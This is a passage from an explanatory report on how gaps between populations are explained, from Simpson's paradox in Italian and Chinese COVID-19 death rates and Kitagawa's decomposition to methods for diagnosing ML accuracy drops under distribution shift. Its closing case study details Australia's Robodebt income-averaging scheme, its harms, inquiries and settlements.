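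These checks can establish whether a difference exists, whereas PercentExplained cannot establish whether people moved in the way an explanation describes. However, the checks do not establish what caused the difference. A language model that compared the two census groups might report that high earners are more often men, and a count would probably confirm it. A policymaker would still not know whether the reason was discrimination, working hours, choice of occupation or something else, and each would call for a different policy.

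## Why a death rate or a model's accuracy differs between two populations

The death rate from a disease, or the accuracy of a model, can also differ between two populations. Part of the gap may come from differences in who is in each population, and part from similar people having different results in each. The two parts need different responses, but the overall gap does not show how large each part is.

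### Italy and China in early 2020

By March 9, 2020, Italy had reported 357 deaths among 8,026 confirmed cases of COVID-19, a case fatality rate of 4.4%. A large Chinese study published in February had found 1,023 deaths among 44,672 cases, or 2.3%. The higher rate in Italy could be mistaken for evidence that the disease was about twice as dangerous to catch there, perhaps because hospitals were coping worse.

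But von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, pointed out that Italy's rate was lower in every age group except children under ten, where neither country had recorded a death. The table combines the age groups below 50.

| Age | Death rate, Italy | Death rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 22.2% | 46.5% |
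| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 8.8% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19.1% | 3.2% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | | |

About 60% of Italy's confirmed cases were people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's. Older patients died more often in both countries, so Italy's overall death rate was higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

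Italy's older population is a better but incomplete explanation. The median age is 45.4 in Italy and 38.4 in China, but people over 80 were also overrepresented among confirmed cases, and more so in Italy. They made up 7.5% of Italy's population and 19.1% of its confirmed cases, compared with 1.8% and 3.2% in China. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that testing policy and the amount of contact between generations may also have affected the ages of the confirmed cases.

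### What a causal analysis adds

To go beyond the arithmetic, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume a simple causal model in which the country where someone tests positive affects their chance of dying in two ways. The country affects the ages of confirmed cases, and age affects the risk of death. The country also affects the risk for people of the same age, through hospital beds, air pollution, government policy and everything else that differs between countries. They call this second group of influences the country's "approach".

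With this picture, we can estimate how China's overall death rate would change if only the ages of its cases or only its death rate at each age were different. If China had kept the ages of its cases but had Italy's death rate at each age, its overall rate would have been 0.8 percentage points lower. If it had kept its own death rate at each age but had cases as old as Italy's, its overall rate would have been 3.3 points higher. Italy's actual overall rate was 2.2 points higher than China's.

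These figures can be read as effects of the country only if we assume that no unmeasured factor influences more than one of country, age and death. The researchers call this assumption strong, though perhaps not entirely unrealistic. A more serious problem is that the data cover only people who tested positive, and who gets tested depends on both country and age.

Suppose that in each of two countries 1,000 people over 70 catch the disease and 60 die. One country tests only people ill enough to need a hospital, finds 300 cases and reports a death rate of 20%. The other tests everyone and reports 6%. The disease and the care are the same in both countries, and comparing people of the same age does not remove the difference between the reported rates.

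The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* shows how much testing can affect a death rate. Its 3,711 passengers and crew had 3,063 tests, and 318 of the 619 people who tested positive had no symptoms. Nearly half of the 619 were 70 or over, but only seven (1.1%) had died.

So the age table does not prove that Italian patients received better care. Patients die some time after they test positive, and in a fast-growing outbreak many cases are recent. Italy's early rates may therefore also have looked low partly because some patients had not yet died.

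Later reports fit that suspicion but do not confirm it. Among Italian cases aged 80 or over, the cumulative death rate rose from 13.2% on March 9 to 31.1% on May 26. Italy's approach appeared better than China's until around mid-March, and worse after that. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that northern Italy's health system was reported to be close to collapse in the same weeks, but they say they can only speculate about the cause. Overloaded hospitals, delayed deaths and a change in who got tested could each have raised Italy's death rates.

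### Kitagawa's decomposition

The two effects for March, −0.8 and +3.3, add up to 2.5 points, not 2.2, because the effect of changing the death rates depends on the ages of the people they apply to. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap into two parts that always add up to the whole gap.

Let $w$ be a group's share of the population and $r$ its death rate. For countries A and B, the difference between the overall rates is

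$$\sum_g (w_g^B-w_g^A)\,\frac{r_g^A+r_g^B}{2}\;+\;\sum_g (r_g^B-r_g^A)\,\frac{w_g^A+w_g^B}{2}$$

The first sum is the composition part, which comes from differences in the groups' shares of the population. The second is the rate part, which comes from differences in the rates within groups. Each difference in share is multiplied by the average of the two countries' rates for that group, and each difference in rate is multiplied by the average of their shares.

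Suppose 90% of the people in country A are young and 10% are old, with death rates of 0.5% and 10%. Its overall death rate is 1.45%. In country B, 60% are young and 40% are old. Both groups have lower death rates than in country A, at 0.4% and 9%, but the overall rate is higher, at 3.84%.

| Group | Composition part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|
| Young | $-0.3\times0.45=-0.135$ | $-0.1\times0.75=-0.075$ |
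| Old | $+0.3\times9.5=+2.85$ | $-1\times0.25=-0.25$ |
| Total | +2.715 | −0.325 |

The two parts add up to the gap of 2.39 percentage points. A health minister in country B who saw only the overall rates might reorganise the hospitals to copy country A's. If country B's lower rates at each age reflect better care, copying country A would make things worse for patients of every age.

Turning A into B in two steps gives the same result if we average over the order of the steps. If the ages change first, the overall rate rises by 2.85 points, and changing the death rates then lowers it by 0.46. If the death rates change first, the overall rate falls by 0.19, and changing the ages then raises it by 2.58. The average effect is +2.715 for the ages and −0.325 for the death rates. Kitagawa's split is therefore the Shapley value for two factors, the same method lenders use to rank their reasons for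 refusing an application.

The average hides how much the order can matter. The next table applies the formula to the counts von Kügelgen and colleagues published for Italy, with China's figures fixed at their February values. Entries are in percentage points.

| Italian report | Gap with China | Rate part, using China's ages | Rate part, using Italy's ages | Kitagawa's rate part | Kitagawa's composition part |
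|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | +2.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | +3.1 |
| May 26 | +11.4 | +3.8 | +8.0 | +5.9 | +5.5 |

In March, the analyst's choice of whose ages to use hardly affects the conclusion. By late May, differences at the same age account for either a third or 70% of the gap, depending on that choice. Both figures are correct, like the two sets of reasons for refusing the imaginary loan applicant. An official who hears only one of them will think the question is more settled than it is.

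Misleading totals were common in the pandemic data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared 11 countries and the *Diamond Princess*, and in 64 of the 132 ordered pairs, the effect of patients' ages and the effect of the approach to the pandemic had opposite signs. South Africa's overall death rate in May, 2.1%, was slightly lower than China's 2.3%, but its rate was higher in every age group from 30 upwards. A government looking for a successful policy to copy could have chosen South Africa's, even though its overall rate was lower because its patients were younger.

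Even when differences in composition explain most of a gap, they do not settle whether the gap is acceptable. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants; within departments, women had a small advantage. Investigators found no wrongdoing by the university because they did not consider the effect of department choice unfair. That was a judgement about fairness, and it did not explain why women chose those departments.

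### When a model's accuracy falls

The same reasoning applies to a model that makes more mistakes in a new place. Its error rate is an average over different kinds of people, so it can rise because the new place has a larger share of people whose outcomes are hard to predict, or because the model does worse on the same kinds of people. Machine-learning researchers write $X$ for the model's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome it predicts. They call a change in who is present an $X$-shift, and a change in how outcomes depend on inputs a $Y|X$-shift.

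A model may use dozens of inputs, and some combinations of them may occur in only one of the two places. Kitagawa's formula then fails, because it needs a rate for every group in both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two places only on a shared population, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common people with inputs $x$ are in the source and the target, the shared population has

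$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Anyone whose inputs occur in only one of the places gets a weight of zero. To estimate the weights, the software trains a second model to predict from a person's inputs which dataset they came from, and it gives the most weight to people whose dataset the model can't predict confidently.

Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates for people with inputs $x$ in the source and the target, and let $E$ stand for an average over the population in its subscript. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

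$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar cases}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relationship}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

In this invented example, a model is trained mostly on young people and then used on an older population.

| Age | Share of source | Share of shared population | Share of target | Error in source | Error in target |
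|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| 25–64 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 0% | 44% | unknown | 50% |

The error rate rises 24 points, from 14% in the source to 38% in the target. In the shared population, it would be 20% with the source's error rates, and this 6-point increase comes from hard but familiar cases. With the target's error rates it would be 23%, and the additional 3 points come from a changed relationship. The remaining 15 points come from unfamiliar cases in the target.

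Each term suggests a different repair:

| Largest term | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| Hard but familiar cases | Retrain on the existing data, giving more weight to people who resemble the target |
| Changed relationship | Collect new outcomes from the target, or add an input that explains the difference |
| Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on the kinds of people the source lacked |

The method needs outcomes for enough people in the target population to measure the model's errors there, but fewer than it would take to train a new model. It also depends on how the shared population is defined, which can be done in more than one way. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice. They also warn that the division between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be somewhat arbitrary.

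Small overlap is a bigger problem, because the term for a changed relationship then describes only the few kinds of people found in both places. It may be close to zero even if the relationship has changed for everyone else. In the example, nobody can know whether people over 65 would have been just as hard to predict in the source. If they would have been easier to predict there, the relationship has changed for them too, but the method attributes all of their extra errors to unfamiliar cases.

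### Three versions of an employment model

Cai and colleagues tested their method on models that use census data to predict whether someone has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct answer for each test.

In one test, researchers trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The method used to explain the drop attributed much of it to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginians alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

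Leaving out an input can change the relationship between the remaining inputs and the outcome, even when nothing works differently in the new place. Suppose 80% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs in both states, but 20% of West Virginians and 40% of Marylanders are graduates. Without the education column, otherwise identical people have a 56% chance of having a job in West Virginia and a 62% chance in Maryland. With the column, the gap is explained by Maryland's larger share of graduates. Whether a gap comes from who is present or from how outcomes depend on inputs therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst has. Similarly, without data on age, the whole gap in fatality between Italy and China would count as a difference in rates.

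The other two tests were about age. When the training data included only people aged 25 or under, the model was 66% accurate on the general population, and the method attributed the fall mainly to unfamiliar cases. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy to 73%. When the data included all ages but too many young people, accuracy was 69%, and the term for hard but familiar cases was larger. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy to 80%.

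These tests show that the method can identify the right kind of shift when its designers know the answer, but not that an analyst in West Virginia would have thought of education. The method detects that something about the relationship has changed. People then have to guess what changed, and a wrong guess could sound as convincing as a correct one.

Cai and colleagues also found a case where fixing one kind of shift made another worse. Their models classified land use in satellite images and lost accuracy on more recent ones. They tried a popular technique that trains a model to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the change in the images. But the relationship between the model's representation and the correct labels became less stable, and the model did no better on the new images than one trained normally.

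### Dividing the fall among causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more specific explanation than "the inputs changed" by dividing a change in a model's performance among causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the way one variable depends on its direct causes, such as how patients' blood pressure depends on their age. The researchers start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and consider that each variable's mechanism may have changed.

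For every combination of mechanisms, the software estimates how well the model would do if only those mechanisms had changed. It gives more weight to the source examples that would become more common. The Shapley formula then divides the total change in performance among the mechanisms. With two mechanisms, one for who is in the population and one for their outcomes, this is Kitagawa's decomposition again.

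The method relies on three assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct, and the data include every variable in it.
- The mechanisms can change independently of each other.
- Anything that can happen in the target also happens at least sometimes in the source.

The last assumption is necessary because the software can only reweight examples it has. If a condition affects 0.1% of source patients and 20% of target patients, each source patient with the condition has to count 200 times, so a few unusual patients could determine the result. If no source patient has the condition, the calculation is impossible. Zhang and colleagues found these weights somewhat unstable in their own experiments.

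The causal graph matters because the same fall in performance can have different causes. Suppose a model always predicts that $Y$ is half of $X$. In one case, $Y$ causes $X$, and the average of $Y$ rises from 0 to 2. In another, $X$ causes $Y$, and the average of $X$ rises from 0 to 2. With the simple equations that Zhang and colleagues use, the model's average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, but the whole rise should be attributed to the change in $Y$ in the first case and to the change in $X$ in the second. They add that observational data generally cannot show which variable causes the other, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

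A wrong causal graph can make one change look like two. Suppose half of all patients have a risk factor, and the share of them who get a disease rises from 20% to 40%, while it stays at 20% for everyone else. Only one mechanism has changed. An analyst who draws the arrow backwards, from the disease to the risk factor, will correctly observe that the disease rose from 20% to 30% of patients and that the risk factor rose from 50% to 67% of the sick, but these will look like two separate problems.

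Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. When only the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ had changed, the correct graph attributed all of the increase in error to that mechanism, while the reversed graph split it between two mechanisms. The researchers think the split answer may still be meaningful, though less concise. The difference matters more to someone with a limited budget, who might spend half of it on a problem that is only a side effect of the other.

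They also applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the Midwest and tested on four in the South. They removed some of the older Midwestern patients to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that increase, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages.

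Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6%. This worked better than training on the 250 available Southern patients, or on those and the Midwestern patients together. The attribution therefore led to a useful repair, but the share attributed to age was not a forecast of how much the repair would reduce the gap. The attribution of the other 70% of the rise is harder to assess because it depends on a causal graph that the researchers took from earlier work, and there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

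Causal knowledge is still necessary with newer methods. The 2026 method by Bewley and colleagues is easier to apply because it doesn't need a causal graph, but its shares only describe which proportions changed.

### Which kind of shift is more common

If most falls in accuracy had the same cause, a developer could start with the repair that usually works. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, investigated whether they do in tabular data (rows and columns). They tested 22 kinds of algorithm in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets from the US census and traffic records. Their collection of test cases is called WhyShift.

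They used Cai and colleagues' method to analyse 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relationship accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) The table shows the seven examples they examined most closely.

| What the model predicts | Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from a changed relationship |
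|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Whether someone has moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi rides over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
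| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last example to change who is present. Among the natural shifts, such changes were prominent only in those over time. Liu and colleagues suspect that relationships often change in tabular data because important columns are missing. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

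A larger study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), analysed 7,650 pairs from three census datasets. It again found that changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome were more common in tabular data, whereas changes in the inputs were more common in images. The two teams share members and much of their data, so this is not independent confirmation.

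The result matters because many algorithms for handling data shifts, and most tests of them, assume that only the inputs change. In the WhyShift tests, no type of algorithm was always best. Those that did best in the target population mostly did so because they had also done better than the others in the source population, and their accuracy fell about as much as the others' did.

To move an income model from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between the two places. This group included graduates in management, business and education. Adding 250 people from this group in Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 people chosen at random.

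The 87.2% figure covers only economic and traffic data and excludes pairs with smaller falls. It also depends on which columns each dataset has, and the income data, for instance, had only nine. With more columns, some of the changed relationships would become changes in composition, as happened in the employment example when Cai and colleagues added education.

### Did English explain the fall in Puerto Rico?

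Liu and colleagues noticed that the jobs with the largest differences require communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. They added a census column for how well each person speaks English, and the fall in accuracy shrank from about 10 points to about 2. The same column made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota.

The improvement in accuracy does not show that Puerto Ricans earn less because they speak less English, or that English lessons would raise their incomes. Liu and colleagues claim only that the missing column may be one cause of the changed relationship, and accuracy could have improved even if it were not. Suppose the model learned in California that people who speak little English tend to earn less. In Puerto Rico it would then predict low incomes for many more people, and those predictions would often be right if incomes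 there were low for some other reason, such as the job market, which the researchers list among the differences between the two places.

Adding the column could therefore make the model's predictions more accurate without explaining why people earn what they do. That may be enough for a company that only needs accurate predictions in Puerto Rico, provided it checks them there. A government deciding whether to pay for English lessons would need evidence on whether lessons raise incomes, such as the results of assigning places by lottery.

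## Robodebt: averaged income read as undeclared income

The Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt used only division and subtraction, not machine learning. This report includes it because an official inquiry documented in full how a wrong explanation of a mismatch between two datasets led to mass harm. The harm from the census income maps was hypothetical, but under Robodebt, several hundred thousand people received demands for money.

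The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its findings in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme began, operated and ended.

### From an annual total to a fortnightly debt

People on Australian benefits had to report their earnings for each fortnight, and those who earned more than a set amount received less. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, but they didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Robodebt compared the two sources:

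1. Software looked for people whose employers had reported more income than they had declared.
2. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wrote to them and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights the employer had stated. Often this meant all 26 fortnights of the year.
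4. If the average for a fortnight was higher than the person had reported, the system took the difference as undeclared income.
5. The department demanded repayment of the benefit that the person would not have received with that extra income, and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and goes on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income.

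| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income reported to the department | none required | A$0 |
| Inferred undeclared income | none | A$1,000 |

The system infers A$13,000 of undeclared income, although the person hid nothing. The resulting debt is smaller. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule), a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights the debt would be A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

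Now imagine a second person who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and reported no income. The tax office has the same annual figure for both people, A$26,000, and both reported zero while on benefits. No calculation from these two numbers can distinguish the honest person from the dishonest one. As with Kulinski and Inouye's maps, the data fit more than one explanation, and the system always applied the one that produced a debt.

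Averaging gets the annual total right, so one might expect its errors to cancel out. They do over the whole year, but not over the part that counts. If $Y$ is the annual income, $y_t$ the actual income in fortnight $t$, and $B$ the set of fortnights on benefits, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{26}\left(\frac{Y}{26}-y_t\right)=0,\qquad\text{but usually}\qquad \sum_{t\in B}\left(\frac{Y}{26}-y_t\right)>0$$

The second sum is positive because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning less than usual. The method therefore tended to create false debts for honest people with uneven incomes, and these debts were larger when incomes were more uneven.

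Income averaging was often used on people with uneven incomes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially badly affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Someone who finishes a degree in December and starts work in January has a year much like the one in the table.

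### Why the department expected so many debts

The department had compared these records for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted staff to review the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because the mismatch was large and an overpayment likely. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

The department counted 866,857 mismatches for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013, or about 289,000 a year. Officials seem to have assumed that these were mostly uncollected debts. But the Royal Commission noted that a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. The old reviews were also a poor guide to the remaining files, because staff had chosen the most suspicious files to review.

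The explanation suited the politics of the time. The government wanted savings, and the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to deliver A$1.7 billion over five years. In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". People who believed that welfare cheating was widespread would have readily accepted hundreds of thousands of cases of undeclared income. Holmes wrote that the evidence before her inquiry showed that welfare fraud was minuscule.

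### Recipients had to disprove the debt

The department previously had to find evidence of an overpayment, but under Robodebt it presumed one unless the recipient could show otherwise. Recipients sometimes had to do this for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

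Many people never had a real chance to answer. The department wrote to the postal or online addresses it had on file, which were often out of date for people who had left benefits years before. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Failing to reply was therefore weak evidence that someone had something to hide, but the system still raised debts against people who didn't reply.

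Answering the first letter could be just as risky. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. Some confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the department would then average it. By January 27, 2017, the department had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been subject to the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so nobody could tell from them where the error was.

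### What officials knew

The Social Security Act bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, therefore had doubts about the scheme before it existed. The table lists the main legal advice that the Royal Commission describes.

| Date | Source | Advice | What happened next |
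|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | Averaging might not be consistent with the Act | Cabinet received a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| Early 2017 | A lawyer at Social Services | Averaging was open to the department "as a last resort" | Social Services gave this advice to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in a draft | The Act did not permit averaging of this kind | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
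| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor's office | Averaging could not establish the debt of a woman who had gone to court | Human Services recalculated her debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | An average could not prove a debt without evidence of steady income over exactly matching periods | The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November |

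When the lawyers objected in 2014, a policy adviser also warned in a note that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. The adviser doubted the inference itself as well as its legality.

In February 2015, officials told ministers in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the memo on February 20, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and consider the necessary legal changes. By March 3, the version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required and that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25. The expected number of reviews had not changed and the expected savings had barely changed, so the Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought averaging had been dropped.

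The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later reached a firmer conclusion about Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, finding that he intentionally misled officers at Social Services while they were preparing the submission.

### Why complaints and rulings did not stop it

In September 2016, Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister in writing that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how it worked.

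The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also examining the scheme, including its legality. Social Services first gave him only the favourable 2017 advice. When he asked for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 document and claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the income figures, but the plan had always included that opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

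In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported technical problems but accepted that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". This was true only in the narrow sense that the software correctly divided annual income by 26 fortnights, because the available information did not include when people had earned the money. The online system resumed, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report to anyone who questioned the scheme.

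People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. Human Services disagreed, but it neither appealed nor changed its method. It followed the tribunal's instructions in each case and obtained other evidence for that person, which could correct their debt, but it kept averaging income for everyone else. First-level rulings were not published, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

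When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it from other evidence in the hope of ending the case, rather than defend averaging before a judge. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a Federal Court declaration that averaged income from tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### The defence

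During the scheme, ministers argued that they were recovering public money from people not entitled to it, and that the system had not really changed. In 2018, when the Ombudsman asked again whether the scheme was legal, officials told him that averages were the best available evidence and that they used averages only when people had supplied nothing better.

The claim that averaging was not new was partly true. Human Services had used it before, but in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average reflected their actual income. "Last resort" is a poor description of a method that produced debts for 76% of the people subject to the online system. Averaged income was also not the best evidence available, because the department could legally require employers to provide pay details, as its staff had done under the old process.

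APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes that Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, apologised for it in June 2020. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he defends his own role, saying that officials devised the plan, that he relied on their advice, and that the scheme began operating after he had left the portfolio. He adds that the Cabinet submission included a pilot to catch problems.

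The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted much of this. It cleared him of corrupt conduct and found that he was not obliged to realise that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, because ministers were expected to rely on their departments. The February memo he received had stated that legislation would be needed, but the March proposal stated that it would not. His argument concerns what a minister could reasonably have known and does not justify reading averaged income as undeclared income. The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot before the full launch.

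### The people and the money

In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a central claim in a class action by recipients. The government then cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averages. The Royal Commission reports that the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. Because the two totals are so close, the A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunded debts. If so, adding the refunds to it would count them twice.

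Other counts are higher, including the 526,000 people given in Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*. It also reports that the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million when it was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion. All these counts include some people who really had been overpaid, and the government cancelled their debts too. A debt based on average income could not show who they were or how much they had been overpaid.

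The scheme harmed people psychologically as well as financially. People received demands for thousands of dollars that they could not understand, sometimes at Christmas, and the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme had made many of them feel like criminals. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the Commission attributed at least three known suicides to the scheme.

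### Settlements and findings in 2025 and 2026

The first class action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then found evidence of what officials had known, and the recipients' lawyers appealed in September 2024 to reopen the settlement. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said would make the settlement the largest from a class action in Australian history. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, which adds legal and administration costs to the compensation.

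Beach (2026) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on June 23, 2026. The recipients had added a claim of misfeasance in public office, alleging that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether this was true. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The written-off debts, the 2022 payments and the new settlement add up to about that much, so most of the cost appears to be money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

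The payments were still in dispute in August, when the company that had funded the lawsuit appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and benefit income tests for about 125,000 people (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

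In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It reversed that decision after Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals. In March 2026, it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions to its inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

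Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make a bad inference easier to spot. The commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind expected savings from compliance measures, and make the rules that automated systems follow available for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that the body replacing the Administrative Appeals Tribunal publish first-level social security rulings that raise important legal points. In September 2026, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it, and let them seek a review. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on the bill when Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported on it.

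### The check that would have exposed the error

The most direct check was to pick a small random sample of inferred debts, obtain the payslips, and recalculate each debt from what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. If only one debt in ten were false, the chance of finding no false debts in a random sample of 50 would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The department, whose staff were used to reviewing 20,000 files a year, could have estimated the share of false debts to within about ten percentage points by checking 100.

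The department could also have tested averaging without collecting new payslips. In its old reviews, it had obtained detailed pay information from many employers. It could have applied averaging to those files and compared the results with the debts its staff had already worked out. Because staff had chosen those files for their likely overpayments, the test would probably have made averaging look better than it was, but it should still have shown false debts for people with uneven incomes.

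The Royal Commission's overview mentions no comparison of the debts with better evidence before the launch. The 2015 pilots did not provide one, because their staff also relied on the tax data when people did not respond. The pilots tested whether the process could raise debts but did not check whether people owed them. The department later compared individual debts with better evidence, but only when a tribunal ordered it to or a lawsuit threatened the scheme. In Masterton's case, the recalculated debt was zero.

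## How a wrong explanation becomes a decision or a rule

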